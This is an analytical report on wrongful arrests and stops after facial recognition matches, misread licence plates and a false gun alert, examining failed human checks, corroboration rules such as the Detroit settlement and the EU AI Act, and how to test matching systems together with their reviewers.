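The policy does not explain how to make that determination. According to the ACLU, it sets no minimum image quality and names no evidence that officers must find before they hold a lineup or request a warrant. It does not require a supervisor to review the warrant request or specify what officers must tell a judge. It also gives no guidance on systems other than FACES, so it may not have covered the search that led to Dillon.

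Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably read the policy as allowing a lineup to count as the agency's own determination. The word "solely" weakens the policy because almost any second piece of evidence meets the requirement, including evidence that the search itself produced. The policy requires more than a match but does not specify what would be enough.

An officer can know the rule and still not follow it. In Nevada, Jason Killinger sued over his arrest by an officer named Jager. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes Killinger's lawyers' account of Jager's sworn testimony in January 2026. Jager reportedly accepted full responsibility and said that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that there was none.

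### Matches that pass between agencies

The warnings that come with a match can also get lost when it passes from one agency to another. The deputy who arrested Dillon worked for Lee County, where Dillon lived, and had taken no part in the investigation. When Dillon protested, the deputy replied, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." He had a signed warrant and little reason to question it.

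Angela Lipps was living in Tennessee when face recognition software linked her to a series of bank frauds under investigation in Fargo, North Dakota. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested the 50-year-old grandmother at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children. She spent six months in jail. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that she is now suing the city and a detective. The marshals' job was to find the woman named in the warrant, so arresting her did not confirm that she had committed the fraud.

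Jalil Richardson was at work in Charlotte, North Carolina, when someone stole a car 400 miles away in Jacksonville. According to the ACLU, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office described its search result as an "85% match" and did nothing further except show the victim a photo lineup. Police arrested Richardson in March 2026 and extradited him to Florida. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he had spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. His employer's attendance records could have provided a simple check on the match before he was extradited.

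The search may not begin with the police. In a letter about Kimberlee Williams, the ACLU (2026) quotes a memo from a fraud investigator at SunTrust bank to a Maryland detective. The investigator wrote that someone answering an alert had used face recognition software to suggest Williams as the suspect. He then compared her arrest photographs with stills from the bank and called the result an "identification". The detective therefore received the software's suggestion as a bank investigator's conclusion. Maryland police later had Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, arrested.

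In an Ohio case, the judge may not have known that police had used face recognition. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief supporting the defence, describes a detective who knew that a face search result was only a lead but left this warning out of his request for a search warrant. He wrote that police had "received an identification" from a fusion center, an office where agencies share intelligence, and did not mention face recognition or that the search had returned photographs of several people. NACDL is an association of defence lawyers, and its account is one side's argument.

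### The number of known wrongful arrests

As of July 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. The complaint describes 15 people's cases, counting Dillon's and that of Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015. Lynch said his match was false but could not get the evidence he wanted to challenge it.

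That list omits at least three reported cases, which would bring the total to 18. They are Killinger's in Nevada, Alain Vizcay Osorio's in Kentucky, and that of a man whom Payne calls "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). Nick's case involved the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, as Dillon's and Richardson's did.

These totals are a minimum and will rise as older cases become public. In the 13 cases where the complaint dates both the arrest and the first public report, the median gap was eight months. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St Louis took more than three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took almost five. People who plead guilty to a lesser charge, or who never learn that a search led police to them, may not appear in any count.

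The total also cannot be turned into an error rate, because that would require the number of arrests that followed face searches, including arrests of guilty people, and American police do not publish a national figure. The 15 or 18 cases therefore cannot show whether wrongful arrests are a tiny or a substantial share of the arrests that begin with a match, but they do show which checks police omitted.

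### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Osorio's lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the Florence Police Department, to proceed. In August 2024, a man had tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank, and Osorio's lawyers allege that Kilmer relied solely on face recognition to identify Osorio as that man. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

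The search results may have given Kilmer a reason for doubt. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter article about the lawsuit, the software returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. At least one of them had to be innocent, and the lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose Osorio.

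Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to Reuters, as quoted by ID Tech. He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from lawsuits for damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case this early, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The ruling therefore did not decide what happened, and Kilmer can still dispute the claims. Florence police also had a policy that a match was only a lead, and Osorio's case includes an alleged breach of that policy.

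Other courts do not have to follow the decision, and it may not help people whom a witness also picked from a lineup. Police in Dillon's case can argue that Wilson's identification corroborated the match, and the judge in Porcha Woodruff's case did not decide whether a face search taints the lineup that follows.

### Rules that require more than a match

Detroit addressed the problem in its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams. Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone based only on a face match, or only on a match followed by a lineup. Before they can hold a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. A phone record that places the suspect near the scene would qualify, but a second officer's opinion that the suspect looks like the person in the video should not.

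Under this rule, Wilson should never have seen Dillon's photograph. When O'Connell requested the lineup, the match was his only evidence against Dillon, and the plate search produced no more.

A determined officer could still get round such a rule with evidence that is independent but weak. Many innocent people live in the same city as the culprit or have a conviction for a similar crime. Officers can also keep checking until something fits. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of seeming to incriminate an innocent person. After five independent checks, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the officer reports only the checks that seem incriminating, the judge sees a match with apparent corroboration and doesn't learn about the checks that found nothing. A requirement to find supporting evidence therefore works properly only if officers must also disclose the evidence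 against their theory.

Indiana put a similar restriction into state law in 2026. According to the ACLU, both Indiana and Detroit prohibit an arrest based only on a face match followed by a photo lineup. The Indiana law covers every police department in the state, while the settlement binds only Detroit, but both leave the difficulty of deciding how much the additional evidence must prove. Rules that focus on lineups may also miss other checks that only repeat the face comparison. Police arrested Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland after an officer confirmed the likeness.

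Other American rules restrict the search instead of the arrest. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) discusses state laws that require probable cause or limit searches to serious or violent crimes, and considers a special warrant for face recognition. These limits should reduce false matches by reducing searches, but they don't help officers discover the mistake when a permitted search returns a lookalike. The search for the man who approached the girl in McDonald's might well have met the requirement for a serious crime.

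The European Union's AI Act takes a third approach, which relies on reviewers. When a system identifies someone at a distance by comparing them with a database, nobody may act on the identification until at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to one-to-one checks that someone is who they claim to be.

The two people need no evidence beyond the images. If one reviewer wrongly accepts 21% of very close lookalikes, as in Edakoth and colleagues' strictest band, two reviewers whose errors were independent would both accept only about 4%. If the second always agreed with the first, the figure would remain 21%. Real pairs would fall between the two figures, and closer to 21% if the second reviewer knew the first one's answer. The Act calls for separate verification, but its explanatory text allows one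 of the two to be the system's operator, who has already seen the software's ranking.

Police may be exempt from the two-person rule, because the Act waives it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A separate provision on police searches of recorded images prohibits decisions with an adverse legal effect that are based solely on the system's output. This provision has the same weakness as the Jacksonville Beach policy, since a lineup or an officer's opinion could count as a further basis for the decision. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

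### Whether police follow the rules

The broadest evidence on American practice comes from a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025, which examined records from 23 police departments that kept detailed information about face recognition. Officers in 15 of those departments, across 12 states, had arrested people based on a software match, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of those arrests broke the departments' own rules on corroboration.

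The reporters looked at how departments used matches, whether or not the suspect proved to be guilty. That makes their findings better evidence than a list of wrongful arrests, which includes only cases where the safeguards failed. But the figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments where officers ignored the rules in at least one arrest. It does not measure how often they did so, and departments that keep few records may behave differently.

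A very public statement of the right principle does not seem to have changed much in Jacksonville. Richardson was arrested 17 months after prosecutors dropped the case against Dillon. The ACLU alleges that the sheriff's office had not changed how it passed on results. Dillon sued in June 2026, after Richardson's release, so his lawsuit could not have prevented Richardson's arrest.

Detroit's rules are more specific, and a court can enforce them for four years, so officers have stronger reasons to comply than they would with an internal policy. The settlement also requires an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit may uncover older mistakes, but it cannot measure compliance with a rule that did not exist at the time. To measure compliance, Detroit would have to count the face matches that officers dropped because they found no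 other evidence, as well as those that led to a lineup or an arrest.

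## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The examiners, detectives and patrol officers in these cases made different mistakes, but in nearly every case someone in authority had information that could have exposed the error before an arrest or early in a stop. The table lists that information and who saw it. The last two rows cover new cases, a misread licence plate in San Francisco and a false gun alert at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland.

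| Case | What the software compared | Stage that failed | What could have exposed the error | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvi Choudhury | Footage of a burglar and an old custody photograph | Officers' comparison of the images | By his account, clear differences between the faces | Officers who had both images before the arrest |
| Shaun Thompson | A passer-by's face and his brother's photograph | Officer's review of the alert | His identity documents | The officers who stopped him |
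| Brandon Mayfield | A print from a bag and his recorded fingerprint | Verification by other examiners | An area of the print that did not fit | FBI examiners, who explained it away |
| Robert Williams | A poor still and an expired licence photograph | Photo lineup | A salesperson's memory of the thief | Nobody, because police showed the lineup to someone else |
| Porcha Woodruff | A still of a woman and an arrest photograph | Photo lineup | A driver's statement that the woman was his Facebook friend | Police, before the lineup |
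| Robert Dillon | A picture of a suspect and a photograph of Dillon | Warrant request | The culprit was a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away | The investigator but not the judge, according to Dillon's lawyers |
| Denise Green | A licence plate and a list of wanted plates | Reading the plate | The full plate number | A sergeant behind her car, who read only part of it |
| Kenwood High School | No stored record; the software looked for guns in camera images | Passing on the reviewers' decision | The cancellation of the alert | Three reviewers, but not the principal in time |

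The cases differ most in what it would have taken to find the mistake. Mayfield's fingerprint was so similar to the real one that experienced examiners could study both and still be wrong. With a lookalike, closer inspection may not help, and police need another kind of evidence. A licence plate either carries the number or doesn't, so an officer can settle the question in seconds by reading the whole plate.

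Several of the misidentified people also tried to correct the mistake. Choudhury told officers about his work meetings, Thompson showed his documents, and Dillon said on the phone that he had never been to the town. Each gave police something to check, though officers could not simply take their word for it, since guilty people also deny things.

### From a thousand searches to a witness's choice

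Most of the face cases went through a search, a reviewer and a witness. Rates from the experiments can show how well these three stages clear innocent people of suspicion.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches without a threshold and pursue whoever ranks first. The culprit is in the gallery in half of the searches, and the software ranks the culprit first in 90% of those. That puts 450 culprits and 550 lookalikes in first place. Reviewers accept 67% of the culprits and 21% of the lookalikes, the rates that Edakoth and colleagues measured for the closest false matches. Witnesses then pick 55% of the culprits and 20% of the lookalikes, as students did in the Notre Dame lineup experiment. The table also shows the results if the culprit is in the gallery in only a fifth of the searches.

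| People remaining | Culprits / lookalikes, gallery holds culprit half the time | Share guilty | Culprits / lookalikes, gallery holds culprit a fifth of the time | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 450 / 550 | 45% | 180 / 820 | 18% |
| Reviewer accepts | 302 / 116 | 72% | 121 / 172 | 41% |
| Witness picks | 166 / 23 | 88% | 66 / 34 | 66% |

In one scenario, about one in eight people who pass both checks is innocent, compared with about one in three in the other. The software, reviewers and witnesses are equally good in both scenarios, so the difference comes only from the gallery. Police usually cannot tell whether the gallery contains the culprit.

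The reviewer's check multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.67 ÷ 0.21, or about 3.2, and the witness's by about 2.7. Together they multiply the odds by almost nine, which still isn't enough to make up for low starting odds.

By the same arithmetic, to raise the chance of guilt from 88% to 99%, further evidence would have to be about 14 times as likely to turn up for a guilty person as for an innocent one. A phone record placing the suspect near the scene would be strong enough if police would find one for 70% of culprits but only 5% of innocent candidates. Starting from 66%, the same record would raise the chance of guilt to about 96%.

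No police force has measured this whole sequence, and the rates come from people doing different tasks. The reviewers were untrained volunteers with good photographs, and the witnesses were students who had just learned a face. The gallery shares and the 90% are assumptions. Trained examiners might do better than the volunteers, while blurred stills and galleries of millions would probably make every stage less accurate. The percentages illustrate how the stages combine and are not an estimate of how many suspects are innocent.

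### When the same face fools everyone

The calculation also assumes that a lookalike who fools the reviewer is no more likely than any other lookalike to fool the witness. That is hard to believe, because both judge the same resemblance.

Suppose that one lookalike in five is very close. Reviewers accept 65% of these and 10% of the others, while witnesses pick 60% of these and 10% of the others. The averages are still 21% and 20%, so separate tests of reviewers and witnesses would give the same results as before. But the share of lookalikes who pass both checks is now:

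(0.2 × 0.65 × 0.60) + (0.8 × 0.10 × 0.10) = 8.6%

If the errors were independent, the rate would be 0.21 × 0.20 = 4.2%, so the correlated errors let twice as many innocent people through. In the most extreme case, reviewers accept everyone the witness would pick, so their review adds no protection.

| Relation between the two checks | Share guilty, gallery holds culprit half the time | Share guilty, gallery holds culprit a fifth of the time |
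|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 88% | 66% |
| One lookalike in five is very close | 78% | 48% |
| Review adds nothing to the witness's choice | 69% | 38% |

The middle row treats the two checks as independent for culprits, but in practice a culprit whose photograph is a good likeness will tend to pass both, which would offset a little of the damage.

The experimental rates already include part of the overlap, because software chose the lookalikes in both experiments. They don't include the overlap between reviewers and witnesses, because neither experiment showed the same faces to both. Argueta and colleagues observed informally, but did not measure, that students often relied on hairstyle and sometimes rejected a genuine photograph of the culprit because his hair had changed. If a reviewer and a witness both go by hair, they will tend to accept the same wrong person. Choudhury said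 that curly hair was the only thing he had in common with the burglar.

A second algorithm is not a fully independent check either. Each of the four algorithms in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment compared roughly two million pairs of faces, and only about 20 of those pairs fell in its strictest band. If the algorithms' errors were unrelated, the false matches selected from that band would almost never overlap, but three pairs appeared in the selections of two algorithms. Different algorithms can therefore wrongly match the same very close lookalikes, which are also the hardest for people to reject.

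### The licence plate that nobody read

Denise Green's case shows a simpler way for two checks to fail together, in which each officer leaves the check to the other. This account comes from *Denise Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014), a federal appeals court opinion.

On the night of 30 March 2009, Green, a 47-year-old Black woman with no criminal record, drove her burgundy Lexus past a police car fitted with a licence plate reader. These readers photograph passing plates, convert the images to text and check the text against a list of wanted vehicles. The device misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, which was on the list.

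San Francisco police trained officers to read the plate themselves and confirm that the number was wanted before acting on an alert. Alberto Esparza, an officer in the camera car, could not make out the plate in the blurred photograph or see it on the road. He and his partner already had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the alert for other officers to act on. He also asked the dispatcher about 5SOW750, the number in the alert. The dispatcher said the plate was wanted and belonged to a grey GMC truck.

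That confirmation was correct, but it could not reveal the mistake because Esparza had asked about the incorrect number the software produced. A lineup after a face search has a similar weakness because it starts from the suspect the software selected.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the exchange and then saw the Lexus. He noticed that the first three characters of the plate matched but did not read the other four, although nothing blocked his view and he stopped behind Green at a red light. A partial match is poor evidence against a misreading, because a misread plate usually differs from the real one by only one character. If the error is equally likely to be in any of the seven characters, checking three catches it only three times in seven.

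Kim waited for backup, and at least four officers then stopped Green with their guns drawn. They made her kneel, handcuffed her, and searched her and the car. Kim checked the whole plate number only after the search, and then learned that the car was Green's. Green said the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes, while the defendants said it was much shorter.

Kim assumed that Esparza had read the plate, since Esparza never said otherwise. No department policy made either of them responsible for reading it. The defence argued that Kim had reasonably relied on a colleague, and that a truck's plate on a Lexus could itself suggest a crime, because criminals put stolen plates on other cars. A misreading would have explained the mismatch equally well, and Kim could have found out which it was by checking the last four characters. He admitted that if he had read the full plate, he would have had no grounds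 for the stop.

A lower court had ruled for the defendants without a trial. The appeals court reversed that decision because a jury could reasonably find that Kim should have checked, and left the question for trial.

### Confirming a warrant with the agency that entered it

American police have a stricter rule for records in the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database of warrants, stolen property and missing people. A *hit* is a record that appears to match the person or property an officer searched for. According to the Department of Justice, police must have the hit confirmed before they take official action, such as arresting someone or seizing property. The confirmation has to arrive within ten minutes for urgent requests and within an hour for routine ones.

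The agency that entered the record must confirm that the person or property is the one described in the record, and that the warrant or theft report is still valid. If that agency does not answer, the officer's agency asks again and alerts a state official, who must cancel the record. A failure to answer therefore leads to cancellation, whereas Kim took Esparza's silence as a sign that the plate was right.

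Confirmation of this kind might have helped Green, because it would have required comparing her burgundy Lexus with a record for a grey truck. But the rule's examples are arrests and seizures, so the rule may not have applied to the decision to stop her.

Confirming the warrant with the agency that entered it would not have helped Dillon, because the warrant was valid. The mistake was in the evidence behind it, which this procedure does not examine. A face match also has no equivalent of the agency that entered the record. Whoever took a mugshot can confirm whom it shows, but not whether that person committed a later crime somewhere else.

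### The gun alert that reviewers had cancelled

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, reviewers did catch the software's mistake. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside the school after football practice when Omnilert's software, which scans security footage for guns, flagged what he was holding. The software does not identify people, but like a face matcher it has a threshold, and people review the alerts that pass it.

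Four students sued in November 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a summary by the students' lawyers, the company's reviewers missed the error and forwarded the alert. The alert gave a 90% probability of a gun, according to the committee's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). Like the "93% match" in Dillon's case, that figure means little unless someone has measured how often alerts with that score are right.

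Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

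Within 19 minutes, an unclear object in a camera image was being treated as a person with a weapon. According to the lawsuit, police pointed guns at the four teenagers, made them kneel, handcuffed them, and searched them.

The school district's safety office decides whether to call the police, and the district sends alerts to principals only to keep them informed. The Banner, a local news outlet, describes the findings of Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal opened the alert from a text message, enlarged the video, and said they noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department that sent the officers.

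The reviewers were right, so more accurate review would not have prevented this. Their decision needed to reach everyone who had received the alert, especially the dispatcher. The students' lawyers recommend that cancellations go into the dispatch system automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone.

Schools may worry that another check would delay the response to a real gun. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025, in which its software allegedly failed to detect the gun. The ten-minute wait that the warrant rule allows could be disastrous in a shooting. But a dispatcher can look up a cancellation in seconds, and at Kenwood the alert had been cancelled eleven minutes before the principal reported it.

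The system's record gave staff another reason to check. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to the schools over two years required a call to the police. That is fewer than four police calls for every 10,000 flagged objects. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but these figures don't establish that. Some alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so an alert that needed no police was not always a software mistake.

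### Whether known wrongful arrests are few

Police can object that a table of failures doesn't show how often the system works. Only 15 to 18 wrongful arrests after false face matches are publicly known in the United States, while British police alone run about 25,000 searches a month, some of which lead to guilty people. Witnesses also pick the wrong person in cases that involve no software, so a fair assessment would compare face searches with what police would otherwise have done.

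The objection is reasonable, but the number of wrongful arrests and the total to compare it with are both unknown. The next table uses invented figures to show how much these unknowns matter. It starts with 15 known wrongful arrests and assumes that police ran a million searches, which led to 10,000 arrests.

| Wrongful arrests as a share of | If all are known | If one in ten is known |
|---|---|---|
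| All searches | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Arrests that followed a match | 1 in 670 | 1 in 67 |

Dividing the same 15 cases by different totals gives rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. As with London's false alerts, the right total depends on the question. Someone judging how far to trust an arrest based on a match needs the cases as a share of arrests.

The number of known cases is an unreliable guide to the real total. By November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. Police arrested Choudhury two months later, and he found out about the face search only after he complained.

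The cases that become public are also likely to be the ones that were easiest to expose. Dillon lived 300 miles away, Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Spanish police found the man whose print the FBI had attributed to Mayfield. An innocent lookalike who lives near the crime and was alone at the time would have no comparable evidence. This selection may partly explain why, in most of the cases in the table, someone had information that could have exposed the error.

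The benefits are just as hard to measure. A possible match does not by itself solve a crime, and even a correct match may identify someone detectives would have found anyway. To measure the benefits, police would have to record what happened to each lead and what other evidence they had at the time.

A low rate of wrongful arrests would be a good argument for keeping face searches, but a weaker one against requiring independent evidence before an arrest, because police could still run searches and follow up the results. They would lose only the arrests of guilty people against whom they can find nothing except a match and a witness's identification, and there is no national count of those arrests either.

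## How to test a matching system together with its users

Police records cannot currently show how often a match leads officers to the right person or to an innocent one. To find out, researchers need to test the decisions people make after a match as well as the software.

### Testing the decision as well as the matcher

A matcher test checks whether the software scored images correctly. A decision test follows a whole search and records what police would do next, such as dropping the candidate, looking for other evidence or arranging a photo lineup.

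The same search can pass a test of the matcher and fail a test of the reviewer's decision. Suppose the software ranks the culprit third and the reviewer picks the lookalike ranked first. A matcher test that accepts the culprit anywhere in the top fifty candidates counts this as a success, but a decision test counts it as an error because an innocent person is now under suspicion. The reverse happens when the software returns a false match and the reviewer rejects it.

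The most useful results are how many culprits and how many innocent people police would pursue per 1,000 searches. Researchers should report these separately for searches with and without the culprit in the gallery. A force can then estimate its own results under different assumptions about how often its gallery includes the culprit.

The international standards for biometric testing, the ISO/IEC 19795 series, do not cover how to test matching software and its reviewers together. They divide a system into data capture, signal processing, storage, comparison and decision, and concentrate on the algorithm's accuracy. Edakoth and colleagues note that parts of the series deal with attendants and operating staff, but not with people who review matches. Guidelines from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which advises on forensic face comparison, define the reviewer's role, but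 they focus on procedure and treat the review as independent of the algorithm. A force could follow both the standards and the guidelines and still not know how often its software and reviewers together pick the wrong person.

### A study with four arms

An experiment with four *arms*, or groups that each work under a different set of conditions, would separate the software's errors from the reviewers' errors and from the effect of one on the other.

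| Arm | How it reaches a decision | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher alone | The software's top candidate counts as the answer, if it passes any threshold in use | Results without human review |
| Person alone | A reviewer compares the images without seeing scores, ranks or labels | The reviewer's own skill |
| Person shown the answer | A reviewer sees the screen that police normally use | Current practice |
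| Person judging first | A reviewer records a judgement, then sees the answer and can change it | Whether a different order of work reduces anchoring |

All four arms should use the same searches, with reviewers assigned at random to the three human arms. If reviewers who see the software's answer accept more false matches than those who work alone, the answer is probably anchoring them. In the last arm, reviewers judge each search twice, so researchers can also test whether combining the first judgement with the software's score works better than letting reviewers revise that judgement.

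Earlier experiments each included part of this design. Edakoth and colleagues used real false matches but hid the software's answers. Carragher and Hancock showed the answers but used artificial errors. Mueller and colleagues asked people to judge first but used a system that made no errors.

The false matches in the test should come from the software that the police use. Edakoth and colleagues compared their results with those from the second version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test whose developers chose the pairs with an algorithm and then human judgement. People's sensitivity (d′) is between 1.64 and 1.75 on that test, but was 1.24 for the closest lookalikes that the commercial algorithms produced. A force that used the standard test would probably overestimate how well its reviewers catch such lookalikes.

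Researchers can collect false matches by photographing volunteers and searching for them in a police gallery that does not include their faces, so every candidate the system returns is the wrong person. The National Physical Laboratory ran searches of this kind that could have supplied false matches, but its photographs were clearer than most crime-scene stills. A new study should therefore film volunteers with ordinary shop and street cameras.

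The proportion of false matches in the test should also be close to what users see at work, because people are more likely to miss a false match when false matches are rare. A test for officers who review live alerts therefore needs a much smaller share of false matches than a test for those who review candidate lists.

### How many cases a rare error requires

A test with no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a simple rule:

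error-free cases needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate

Researchers need about 3,000 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that reviewers accept the wrong person less than once in 1,000 cases. If one error occurs, they need about 4,700 cases in total.

Cuellar and colleagues chose 167 faces for each run of their experiment because that was enough to measure a hit rate near 99% to within 2.5 percentage points. Each run included 84 searches for people who were not in the gallery. If a run produced no false positives, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3.5%. They dealt with this by repeating the experiment 256 times, which is easy with software but impractical with police staff.

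Comparing two arms takes a different calculation. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

cases per arm ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Testing reviewers on the matcher's own false matches keeps the study small enough to be feasible. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept 21% of these close lookalikes when they work alone and 30% when they see the software's answer. Researchers need about 364 judgements in each arm to detect that difference. With randomly chosen pairs of strangers, the error rate might rise only from 0.1% to 0.15%, and researchers would need about 78,000 judgements in each arm.

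Realistic base rates make the required sample even larger. If only 1% of the matches reviewers see are false, each arm needs 36,400 judgements to include 364 false matches. A hundred reviewers could split these, making 364 judgements each.

These figures assume that the judgements are independent, but judgements of the same pair tend to agree because some lookalikes fool almost everyone. When m people judge each pair and their answers have a correlation of ρ, the number of judgements is worth only:

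effective number = total judgements ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 judgements and a correlation of 0.2, the choice of pairs matters a great deal:

| Different pairs | Judgements of each pair | Effective number of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 25 |
| 100 | 10 | 357 |
| 500 | 2 | 833 |

Using the same pairs in every arm reduces this problem when researchers compare the arms, but not when they estimate an overall error rate. To estimate that rate, a study needs many different lookalikes more than it needs many reviewers.

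### Hidden tests at the Houston crime laboratory

People in an experiment know that someone is checking their work. The Houston Forensic Science Center avoids this by hiding test cases among real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program works.

A separate quality division invents the cases. For fingerprint tests, it entered five sets of prints from staff volunteers in the local police database under false names. Volunteers leave prints on a clean surface, sometimes twisting their fingers to distort the prints. Staff then dust the prints, lift them with tape and write them up as evidence from a burglary or car theft. If a case needs a police request, the request comes in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. The division tells the officer about the test so that a puzzled reply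 to an examiner's question does not reveal it.

The laboratory aims for hidden tests to equal about 5% of each section's casework. By the end of 2018, staff had completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. Unusually neat handwriting gave some away, as did fingerprints that were "too good". One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. Staff who identify a test receive a coffee-shop gift card, and those who mistake a real case for a test pay a dollar.

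Hundl and colleagues report that all 901 results were satisfactory, but the laboratory counted an examiner's work as satisfactory even if the fingerprint search failed to put the right person on the candidate list. The results therefore don't show that the laboratory always found the right person.

Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, studied 376 latent prints from 144 blind test cases. Examiners made no false identifications. But when the person who left the print was in the database, only 41.7% of searches returned a candidate list that included them. A test that began by giving examiners a candidate list would have missed most of the system's failures.

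The absence of false identifications is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if each of the 376 prints was an independent opportunity for an error, the true rate could be as high as 0.8%. At the 0.2% rate in the FBI's latest study, 376 prints would produce no errors almost half the time. The laboratory also kept its fingerprint tests out of state and national databases, where very close lookalikes are more likely, so the tests provide little evidence about errors like the one in Brandon Mayfield's case.

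The firearms results show why a hidden test should report inconclusive answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reported no false identifications or false exclusions in 51 cases, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite correct answer, or 43%. (The published figure of 40.3% also counts 29 items that were unfit for comparison.) When the items came from different guns, 74% of the answers were inconclusive. The laboratory had deliberately made many of these comparisons difficult, but so many inconclusive answers left few chances for a false identification.

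Hidden tests can also expose failures outside the comparison. In one drug case, a form had a ticked box for fingerprint work. A supervisor and an analyst both overlooked it, so nobody requested the work. The laboratory then added a third check. A conventional test of drug analysis would not have found this mistake, which resembles the lost cancellation at Kenwood High School.

Other evidence also suggests that declared tests are too easy. Gardner, Kelley and Pan found in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing* that such tests used high-quality fingerprints and that examiners may behave differently when taking them. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on hidden samples than on declared ones.

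The main cost is staff time. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time employees, but supplies for the hidden fingerprint tests cost $20 in 2018, compared with $6,060 for purchased declared tests. The programme was still running in 2025, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026).

Police could test face searches in the same way, using footage of volunteers. Britain currently runs 25,000 searches a month, so making 1% of them tests would give 3,000 tests a year. If half the volunteers were missing from the gallery and reviewers accepted no false matches for them, a year's results would show that the false-match rate for missing people was below about 0.2%. The force would need a reliable way to stop each test before officers contacted anyone, because the lookalikes on the candidate lists would be real people.

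### Recording searches and following up outcomes

Hidden tests have known answers but may not resemble every real case. To learn from real searches, police need to log each one when an officer submits the image, before anyone knows whether it will help. If they log a search only after it produces a successful lead, they leave out the searches that found nobody and the candidates they later ruled out.

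Each log entry should include the software version, the threshold, the full candidate list, the reviewer's judgement before and after seeing the answer, and any independent evidence for or against the candidate. Cuellar and colleagues want evaluations to cover how users alter images, so the log should also keep the original probe image and any edited version.

Police usually follow up only the candidates whom reviewers accept, so culprits whom reviewers reject can go unnoticed. Suppose reviewers accept 300 of 1,000 candidates, and independent evidence later confirms that 210 of them were the culprit. Police also solve the cases of 100 of the 700 rejected candidates by other means, such as DNA, and find that ten of those 100 were the culprit. If the solved cases are typical, reviewers rejected about 70 culprits, so they correctly accepted 210 of about 280, or 75%.

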